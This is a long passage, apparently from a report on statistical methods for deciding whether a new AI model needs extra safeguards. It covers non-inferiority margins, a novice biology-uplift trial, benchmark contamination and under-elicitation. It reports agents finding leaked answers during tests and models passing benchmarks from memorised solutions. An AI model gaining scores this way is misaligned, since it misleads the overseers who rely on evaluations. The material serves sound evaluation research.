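In the 400-item example, U is 3.0 + 1.645 × 1.93, or 6.2 points, which exceeds the margin of 5 points, so the candidate is not cleared. The p-value for the new null hypothesis is about 0.15, so these data reject neither "no rise" nor "a rise of 5 points or more". Whether the candidate is cleared therefore depends on which of the two hypotheses the developer has to disprove.

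The test can still clear models. With 60 disagreements, the candidate passes if it wins at most 33 of them. It would pass about 82 percent of the time if the two models were truly equal, about a quarter of the time if its true score were 3 points higher, and about 4 percent of the time if its true score were 5 points higher. About 18 percent of equal models would therefore get safeguards they did not need, or a further test.

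Under this rule the developer gains from better measurement. With only 100 items, two equal models would pass about a third of the time, and with 1,600 almost always. Five runs of each model on the original 400 items would raise the 82 percent to about 98. For 80 percent power, the number of items needed is

n = 6.18 × V/(M − Δ)²

where V is the variance of the paired difference on one item. Two equal models need about 370 items with a margin of 5 points, and about 2,300 with a margin of 2. A candidate that is 3 points better, and so within the 5-point margin, also needs about 2,300, because only 2 points separate it from the margin.

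*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an AI paper, uses non-inferiority tests with a 2-point margin fixed in advance and sets the one-sided level at 0.025, as drug regulators prefer. This stricter level favours safety in a non-inferiority test, unlike in a test for a rise, because it makes a model harder to clear. At this level, the upper bound in the example would be 6.8 instead of 6.2, and equal models would pass about three quarters of the time.

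### Non-inferior is not the same as equivalent

An equivalence test has to show that the difference lies between −M and +M. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and both must be significant. With each test at the 0.05 level, this is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between the limits.

Only the upper limit matters for a safeguards decision, since a less capable candidate needs no extra protection, although a large unexplained drop is still a reason to check the test. A one-sided (non-inferiority) test also needs fewer items than an equivalence test. With two equal models and a 5-point margin, 80 percent power takes about 370 items for the one-sided test and 510 for the equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses the one-sided formula for its equivalence-test item counts, so those counts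 provide 80 percent power for non-inferiority but only 60 percent for equivalence.

Significance and clearance are separate results, and all four combinations can occur. These invented examples use a one-sided test at 0.05 and a margin of 5 points:

| Items | Only candidate right | Only reference right | Difference, in points | Upper bound, in points | Significant rise? | Cleared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
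| 400 | 31 | 29 | +0.5 | 3.7 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 36 | 24 | +3.0 | 6.2 | No | No |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | +5.0 | 8.2 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 7,650 | 7,350 | +0.3 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

Real comparisons also produce differences that are statistically significant but small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models do equally well in both languages. McNemar's test was significant for four of twelve models, but all twelve passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The largest of the four differences was 4.8 points, and that model would have failed the equivalence test with a margin of 5.

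Two models with similar scores can also differ on many individual items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* compares two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but they disagreed on 17.7 percent of the problems, and showing that their scores were within 2 points would have taken about 2,730 problems. Even a candidate that passes a non-inferiority test may have learned to solve items that the reference could not. The 400-item example has 36 such items, and someone should read them when the benchmark tests a dangerous ability.

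### A test that cannot tell models apart

With the non-inferiority test, developers no longer benefit from small samples, but they can still benefit from an insensitive benchmark. Suppose a software fault makes both models fail 40 percent of the items. A true rise of 8 points on the unaffected items would appear as 4.8 points overall. With enough items, the developer could show that the rise was below 5 points and clear the candidate.

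Regulators call the missing property assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that "sloppiness" in a non-inferiority trial biases it towards finding non-inferiority. In a trial meant to show that a drug is better, sloppiness usually just makes the trial fail.

A medical trial that compares a new drug with an established one can include a third group of patients who receive a placebo as a safeguard. If the established drug does not beat the placebo, the trial could not have detected a difference between the two drugs either. An AI developer could similarly add a third model known to be clearly weaker than the reference model. If the benchmark does not show that gap at about its usual size, the developer should not use a non-significant difference between the candidate and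 the reference to clear the candidate.

### Scores against a fixed line

The same reasoning applies when a developer compares a score with a fixed line instead of a reference model. Suppose the line is a 50 percent success rate on a type of dangerous task, and the candidate solves 18 of 45 tasks, or 40 percent. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would solve 18 or fewer about 12 percent of the time, so this score does not rule out a true rate at the line.

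To clear the candidate, the developer has to reject the null hypothesis that its true rate is 50 percent or more. The exact binomial method gives an upper bound, which is the highest success rate at which a result this low would still occur 5 percent of the time. For 18 of 45, the bound is about 53 percent, so the test does not rule out a rate of 50 percent. To be cleared, the candidate would have to solve 16 tasks or fewer, because a model with a true rate of 50 percent would still solve 17 or fewer about 7 percent of the time.

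A developer who only checked whether the observed score was below the line would clear a model with a true rate of 50 percent half the time. The drawback of the stricter rule is that a model with a true rate of 40 percent would pass only about a third of the time on 45 tasks. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 150 tasks. A model with a true rate of 30 percent would already have an 80 percent chance of passing with 45 tasks.

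This kind of upper bound accounts only for chance. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the most dangerous ability found in testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because evaluators may have missed a more dangerous one. An upper bound of 45 percent applies only to the model's success rate on such tasks under the test conditions, so a more skilled user might do better with the same model.

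### Where a margin could come from

Medicine has two ways of setting a margin. One uses past trials to estimate the benefit of an existing treatment, then limits how much of it a new treatment may lose. The FDA assessed reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, against an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval was 2.1. The agency allowed a new drug to lose at most half of the 2.1 points, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. A trial ruled out a larger loss, and the FDA approved reteplase.

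A developer could adapt this method if it had already tested a model that needed stricter safeguards. Suppose that model scored 12 points above the reference, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 16. A rise of 8 points could then be enough to require the stricter safeguards, so the margin would have to be well below 8. Setting it at half of 8 would give a margin of 4 points.

But choosing half is also a judgement. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency says that setting the margin as a fraction of a drug's effect does not in itself justify it clinically, because losing a large part of a large benefit may be unacceptable. Its other method starts from the consequences for patients, and draws on experts, patients and earlier trials to help decide what difference would be acceptable. For a safety concern,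 the margin is an acceptable increase in risk.

The draft also says that if no trial of a feasible size could rule out an important difference, the researchers should admit this and not choose "an arbitrary achievable margin". AI developers may be tempted to choose such a margin because dangerous-capability benchmarks are small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists a known noise floor among the acceptable grounds for a margin, alongside service agreements and energy budgets. That may be fine for comparing two sorting programs, but a noise floor shows only what the test can measure, and a rise in a dangerous ability could still matter even if it is too small to measure.

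The closest medical precedent for testing that something is not more harmful is FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). The agency issued it after an analysis had linked a widely used diabetes drug, Avandia, to heart attacks. Companies had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events on a new drug with the rate in a control group. The rule used the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates:

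| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | More data before the company applied for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval possible, but generally with a further trial afterwards |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no further trial of this kind |

The FDA also looked at the estimate itself, so a ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. The middle band is useful because it separates results that are probably acceptable but need more measurement from a final clearance.

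This burden of proof was expensive, and critics had grounds to call it excessive. By 2020 none of the trials had found an increased risk, as Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*. That year the agency withdrew the rule and proposed broader safety testing, according to Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*. A fixed margin can stay in place after the concern that justified it has faded, so a developer should plan to review it.

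Small increases in capability can also add up if every cleared model becomes the next reference. With a 5-point margin and a large enough benchmark, five releases could each pass while being 3 points more capable than the last, leaving the fifth 15 points above the original reference. Comparing every candidate with the original model prevents this, as long as the developer can still run that model on the current version of the test.

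Few AI developers state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* includes an audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the claims came with a margin declared in advance or item-level results for the relevant tasks. According to the audit, the evidence published with the claims does not support them, though they may still be true.

### The objection that no one knows what a score point means

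A critic could call a 5-point margin false precision because nobody can convert points on a virology test into a probability of harm, and that premise is largely right. When OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to making biological threats, half of them with help from GPT-4, it found small gains that were not statistically significant. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* said more research was needed on what gain would mean a meaningful increase in risk. Bova and colleagues modelled capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds partly because data on actual harm were lacking.

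A developer who drops the margin and relies on a significance test still tolerates rises that are too small for the test to detect reliably. For a one-sided test with 80 percent power, that means rises below about 4.8 points with 400 items and below about 14 points with 50. The developer has accepted these limits without defending them, and they grow as the test becomes less precise. An explicit margin may be poorly justified, but outsiders can at least see it and object.

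Another option is to publish the upper bound and let readers apply their own margins. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin its data support. In the 400-item example, that would be 6.2 points. This is good reporting practice, but someone still has to choose a margin to decide whether the model needs safeguards, and a developer who has already seen 6.2 may find reasons to choose 7. For this reason, the EMA's draft strongly discourages choosing margins after the fact. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) gives conditions under which a margin that depends on the data can still carry a statistical error guarantee, but a margin that meets those conditions can still be too large to be safe.

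If nobody can justify any margin, the developer cannot use the comparison to clear the candidate and has to either find other evidence or add the safeguards. The safeguards can burden legitimate users, but leaving them out without that evidence would treat ignorance about harm as a reason to do less.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to learn what a score means is to measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups used harmless stand-ins to work on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

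The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so, with a one-sided p-value of 0.759. The argument at the start of this section would imply that the models gave novices no help.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, and also with models multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The upper end of the interval is above the limit of 1.8 that the FDA used to apply to diabetes drugs.

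Other results in the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with language models and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059). The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers added a Bayesian analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability that they helped.

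Hong and colleagues attribute the wide interval to low completion rates. They had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. They also designed the trial to detect a benefit, not to rule one out. Ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 80 percent power, if the models made no difference, would have taken roughly 360 people in each group.

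The trial's researchers conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful. The trial supports their conclusion if a substantial increase means a tripling of success, but does not settle the question if a doubling is enough. They also caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve.

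## Benchmark contamination and its effect on comparisons

The tests described so far deal with chance error. They assume that a model's answers reflect its ability, which is not true if the model has already seen the questions or can look up the answers. Contamination takes several forms:

- Verbatim items: benchmark questions, often with their answers, appear word for word in the training data.
- Paraphrases: the training data contain reworded or reformatted versions of the items.
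- Leaked solutions: the training data contain official solutions, or another model's answers.
- Answers found during the test: an agent with web access comes across the question and its answer online.

Anthropic found an example of contamination when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's reasoning on one question ended in the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had stayed in the training data despite the company's efforts to remove them.

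### Why more items and runs do not help

Suppose that a share α of a benchmark's items has leaked to a model. The model would solve a share p of these items without the leak, and solves a share q with it. The leak then raises its score, on average, by

α × (q − p)

If 10 percent of a benchmark's items leaked into the training data, and the model solves all of them instead of half, its score rises by 5 percentage points. Repeated runs only narrow the confidence interval around this inflated score. Adding items helps only if the new ones are less likely to have leaked, which is probably not true of items from the same public source.

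### Which way the error goes

If only the candidate was trained on leaked items, the measured rise is too large, and the developer may add safeguards that the model does not need. The measured rise is too small if only the reference was trained on them, so a true rise of 6 points would be measured as 1 point if leaked items added 5 points to the reference's score.

The table applies the non-inferiority test from the previous section, with its 5-point margin, to models that disagree on 15 percent of the items:

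| True rise, in points | Gain from leaked items | Average measured rise | Cleared with 400 items | Cleared with 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 0 | Candidate gains 5 | +5 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | None | +6 | 1% | Less than 1% |
| 6 | Reference gains 5 | +1 | 65% | 99% |

In the last row, the larger benchmark makes the mistake almost certain.

The candidate model is often more exposed to contamination than the reference model, because a public benchmark has had longer to spread online by the time the developer trains the candidate. The reference can also be more exposed, for example if the developer improved its filters after training it. Developers have less reason to check an old model for contamination than a new one, even though missing contamination in the reference is more dangerous than missing it in the candidate.

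### When equal contamination cancels

Contamination cancels in a comparison only if it raises both models' scores by the same number of points, and training on the same leaked items does not guarantee this. Suppose a fifth of the items leaked to both models, and both now solve all of them. The weaker model gains more because it would have failed more of those items. The models no longer differ on that fifth of the benchmark, so a true rise of 6 points shrinks to 4.8, which is below the margin.

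Anthropic published a correction that shows this effect on a small scale. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find information that is hard to locate on the web, but some agents had found leaked answers instead. In runs with several agents working together, an improved check flagged 11 such cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, Opus still got 8 of its 11 right, while Sonnet got 5. The corrections lowered the Opus score by 0.24 points and the Sonnet score by 0.55, so the leaks had narrowed the gap between them by about 0.3 points.

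Contamination can also raise the candidate's score relative to the reference's. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so a large candidate could gain more than a small reference from the same leaked text.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a common method. It takes every 50-character string that starts at a word in the question and calculates the share that occurs in the data. An item counts as clean if the share is below 20 percent, suspicious if it is at least 20 but below 80 percent, and dirty if it is 80 percent or more. The method checks only the questions because answers can be as short as a single letter, so a match does not prove that the answer also leaked.

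For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs and documents in which more than 40 percent of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a benchmark. It also removed documents with canary strings, which are markers that benchmark writers insert so that developers can filter out those documents. The AIME material still got through. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that rephrasing a question often gets it past filters that look for matching strings.

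### Testing the model for exposure

Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they have to look for traces in the model. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items. If a model has never seen a benchmark, it has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the benchmark, in its published order, into about 50 blocks.
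2. Calculate the log-probability that the model assigns to each block.
3. Shuffle the items within the block about 50 times, and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the log-probability of the published order, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean difference over all blocks is above zero.

The false-alarm rate is close to the chosen significance level as long as the published order of the examples is arbitrary, but it may not be. Oren and colleagues suspected that the examples in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files were in a meaningful order.

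The test was tried on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on data that included ten planted test sets. The seven sets that appeared at least ten times all gave p-values below one in ten billion. The three that appeared once gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test missed them. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies of a test set. The method needs the model's log-probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and it cannot rule out that the model trained on paraphrased questions or leaked solutions.

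Another method, dataset inference, compares how well the model predicts the benchmark's text with how well it predicts similar, unseen text. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested two versions of it and one other detection method on 25 models. Across all three, only 201 of 335 results were correct. With samples of 2,000 documents and unseen text of the same kind, the standard version was correct in 28 of 32 results. When the unseen text differed in style or content, this version falsely indicated exposure. The second version, which generates its own comparison text, usually failed to detect exposure with samples this small.

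A negative result from such an audit can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the audit was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of items an audit needs. Let e be the difference between a detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. For 80 percent power in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the number of items is about

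(2.49 / (α × e))²

The reference may be contaminated even if the audit finds no leak. With 400 items and an e of 0.5, the audit can reliably detect only leaks that cover at least a quarter of the benchmark. If the model would have solved half of the leaked items anyway, a leak of that size could add 12.5 points, far more than the 5-point margin. Even with an e of 1, the audit could miss a leak worth 6 points.

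The formula also underestimates the sample sizes that small audits need. It failed at the sample sizes it gave in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues tested it directly, so they had to simulate the planned test instead. They also planted different kinds of leak in a small model's training data. Exact copies left the clearest traces, followed by paraphrases.

### Comparing old items with fresh ones

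For a safeguards decision, how much contamination inflated a model's score matters more than whether the model saw the items. The most direct way to estimate the inflation is to write a new version of each item, with a different answer but similar difficulty, and run the model on both. If the model does much better on the originals, it has probably memorised some of them. The evaluator can test the difference with the paired tests described earlier, comparing two versions of each item instead of two models.

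This method also needs many items. If a model gets one version right and the other wrong on 15 percent of 100 pairs, a one-sided test has an 80 percent chance of detecting inflation only when the inflation is about 10 points or more. The new versions may also be slightly easier or harder than the originals, but a developer can reduce this problem by testing both the candidate and the reference on both versions. If the change in difficulty affects both models equally, a difference between their score changes suggests that one of them gained more from leaks.

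ConStat, a method that Dekoninck and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a model scores higher on a benchmark than its score on a second test of the same ability would predict. The evaluator gives both tests to a group of other models to learn how the two scores normally correspond. If models that score 60 percent on the second test usually score about 63 percent on the benchmark, then a model that scores 60 percent on the second test and 70 percent on the benchmark has an excess of about 7 points. The evaluator then tests whether chance could explain that excess.

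According to *EvalSafetyGap*, this approach needs a defensible second test, and its statistical result does not establish a cause. The excess could come from legitimate practice on one style of question. If most of the other models have also seen the benchmark, inflated scores will look normal.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers even if its training data are clean. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on six sets of medical questions. It distinguishes three kinds of search results, which are websites about the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. A language model reviewed the pages the agent visited to find the last kind. On one benchmark it caught 83 percent of the leaks human reviewers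 had identified, with no false alarms. On another, about 95 percent of its flags were correct.

On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the main agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5 percent of a group of 324 such questions correctly, compared with 84.4 percent when its searches had turned up only links to benchmark-related sites. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others and that difference applied to all of them, the leaks would have added about 3 points to the agent's score. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test.

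CAIS, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* how coding agents with a command line could similarly find existing fixes for the bugs they were supposed to solve. It changed the test environment to prevent this, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways. This kind of contamination tends to grow with ability, because more capable agents are better at finding leaks. It can therefore raise the scores of a candidate model and a reference model by different amounts, even when both have the same web access.

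Anthropic marked nine of Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp answers in single-agent runs wrong because of leaks. Marking every leaked answer wrong overcorrects, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. Blocking the source and repeating the question gives a fairer result.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having engineers check tasks from an older benchmark, and AI companies routinely reported scores on it. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised others to stop too.

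One reason was flawed tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that were not in the bug report. The 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that models often failed. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

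The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording and fix of one task when given only the task's identifying number.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. One hidden test requires a function name that isn't in the bug report, so a competent programmer would probably fail, but a model that has memorized the original fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included memorized details from the software's release notes.

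This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points the exposure added to any model's score, so its findings cannot be used to correct a comparison between two models. Asking a model to recite an item is also an imperfect test of exposure. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a paper about errors in tests that prompt a model with part of an item, cites work showing that models may complete text word for word without explicit training on it. A model could also have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

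OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probing had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdraws the recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 8, less than five months after the original advice, and points out that the flaws affect any internal release decision that relied on these scores.

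### The contamination analysis for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept using SWE-bench Verified. In June 2026, a table in R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's approach, as in the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, was to look for memorised answers and check whether removing them changed the comparison.

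Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the candidate or an earlier model had memorised it. Signs of memorisation included identical code where other solutions were possible, and comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic told the grader to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged solutions whose comments largely matched the original. If any attempt by any model was suspicious, Anthropic removed the task for every model, and then recalculated the scores at many cutoffs.

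At its main cutoff, a probability of 0.7, this removed between 8 and 15 percent of the tasks in each of three benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead, in points | Lead if it narrowed by 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
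| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The lead stayed large at every cutoff, apart from random swings once fewer than about 30 tasks were left. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and pointed to similar gains on its private benchmarks. This conclusion is convincing for leads this large. But a shift of 3.5 points would reverse many of the closer comparisons that safeguards depend on.

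The analysis also contains some evidence that Mythos Preview had memorised solutions. As Anthropic added the suspicious tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic notes that this would be expected if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. OpenAI's audit gives another reason to suspect memorisation. If about 82 tasks are flawed, a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, which means it passed at least 51 of the flawed tasks on average, either from memory or by guessing what the hidden tests required.

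This kind of grader may wrongly flag a correct solution as memorised because there are few sensible ways to fix the bug, and it may miss a memorised solution that the model has rewritten. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect and gives no error rates in this analysis. Trying many cutoffs protects against choosing the wrong one, but it doesn't help if memorisation leaves no visible trace.

Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test on reading scientific charts, were in Anthropic's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 items, and Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the new versions. This is evidence against a large memorisation effect, but 100 items is a small set, and the new ones may have been slightly easier, which could hide some inflation. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, another test with images, because many of the images were in the training data and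 the company could not write enough comparable items.

Mythos Preview scored 86.9 percent on BrowseComp and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7 percent. Without web access or extended reasoning, Mythos Preview answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly. Some of those answers came from deduction, so Anthropic counted only the short ones, which gave 15.1 percent as a better upper bound on memorisation. That bound is almost five times the 3.2-point gap in scores. Without the same figure for Opus 4.6, the gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

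### Private, time-stamped and newly built test sets

Instead of detecting contamination, evaluators can use items that the models cannot have seen. There are several ways to get such items, each with drawbacks.

A private test set stays off the public web. OpenAI now recommends original, privately written benchmarks and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals wrote the tasks. Private items also suit tests of dangerous abilities, since publishing them could be harmful. But outsiders cannot check the quality of private items, and the audits of both SWE-bench sets found many errors even in tests that anyone could inspect. The model's developer also has to keep a private set out of its training data.

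Time-stamped items are test questions created after a model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's cutoff. Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3 percent. Time-stamped items suit comparisons with an older reference model, because questions created after the candidate's cutoff were usually created after the reference's cutoff too. However, the Olympiad has only six problems, which is enough to show a difference of 55 points but far too few to show a difference of 5. The items also go out of date quickly, and an agent with web access can look up the solutions as soon as someone posts them.

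Newly built sets can be larger, with questions either written by people or generated by software as variants from templates. Variants take little effort to produce and can be compared directly with the originals, but a model that has memorised the method for a template may solve all of them. Items from the same template are also related, so they need the clustered standard errors described earlier. Entirely new questions avoid these problems, but they take time to check. SWE-bench Pro, for example, was newer and less contaminated than its predecessor but still had too many broken tasks.

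Clean test sets are usually smaller than old public ones, so a developer may have to choose between more chance error and more bias. If two models disagree on 15 percent of items, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points on a clean set of 100 items and 1.9 points on an old set of 400. The clean set has the smaller typical error, counting both chance and bias, when contamination shifts the comparison by more than about 3.4 points. For a safeguards decision, the clean set is often preferable even when the shift is smaller, because its wide interval reflects how uncertain the result is, while the old set's narrower interval leaves out the error due to contamination.

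## Other systematic errors that a significance test cannot see

Contamination is one kind of systematic error, which shifts a score in the same direction however many items and runs there are. Statisticians call the size of this shift bias. Significance tests and confidence intervals cover only chance error, but the total error depends on both:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a fault in the testing makes the candidate score 4 points too low in the 400-item example. The squared bias is 16, while the paired standard error of 1.9 points gives a variance of 3.6. The typical total error is √19.6, or 4.4 points, and quadrupling the number of items would reduce it only to 4.1. The 95 percent interval would contain the true difference about 45 percent of the time with 400 items and about 1 percent of the time with 1,600, because adding items narrows the interval around the wrong value.

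As with contamination, bias cancels in a comparison only if it shifts both scores equally. The developer may add needless safeguards if bias lowers only the reference's score, and may miss a real rise if it lowers only the candidate's.

### Under-elicitation

A model with too little computing time or a poor prompt may fail items that it could otherwise solve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models larger token budgets than published evaluations usually allow, and let them submit several answers. The average gains over the usual budgets were:

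| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since one correct submission was enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked is closer to the case where the models were told.

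Under-elicitation can lower a candidate model's score more than a reference model's. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as the token budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. A small budget can therefore hide part of a rise in capability and lead the developer to leave out needed safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. Even their budgets may have been too small for some tests, because all ten models tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

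Developers sometimes recognise that a test has not drawn out a model's full capability but have no better test. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic judged that it had under-elicited the model on a test of strategic sabotage, badly enough to undermine confidence in the result. Elicitation methods also improve after release, so Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests leaving a buffer for better methods or treating test results as valid only for a limited time.

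### Refusals counted as inability

Suppose a model could answer a share p of the items correctly but refuses a share r of all items. If it refuses easy and hard items equally often, counting refusals as failures gives an average score of p(1 − r). A candidate that could solve 60 percent of the items but refuses 20 percent would then score 48 percent. That is 2 points below a reference model that could solve 50 percent and never refuses, even though the candidate's ability is 10 points higher.

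The handling of refusals changed Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond by 37.6 percentage points. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave a score of 93.2 percent, with the older Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.6 percent when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. Neither figure measures Fable 5's own ability, because the first includes another model's answers and the second treats a refusal as a wrong answer.

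Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two scores for the next version, Fable 5.1, on SRE Bench. Older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.9 percent with this help and 10.7 percent when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. Fable 5.1 must therefore have solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 41.8 percent, but those tasks may have been easier than the others.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) scored refusals as zero for one set of virology tasks, which makes sense for measuring how much help a model gives in practice. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards should instead measure what it could do if someone got round its refusals, because scoring refusals as zero could make a model with existing safeguards appear not to need them.

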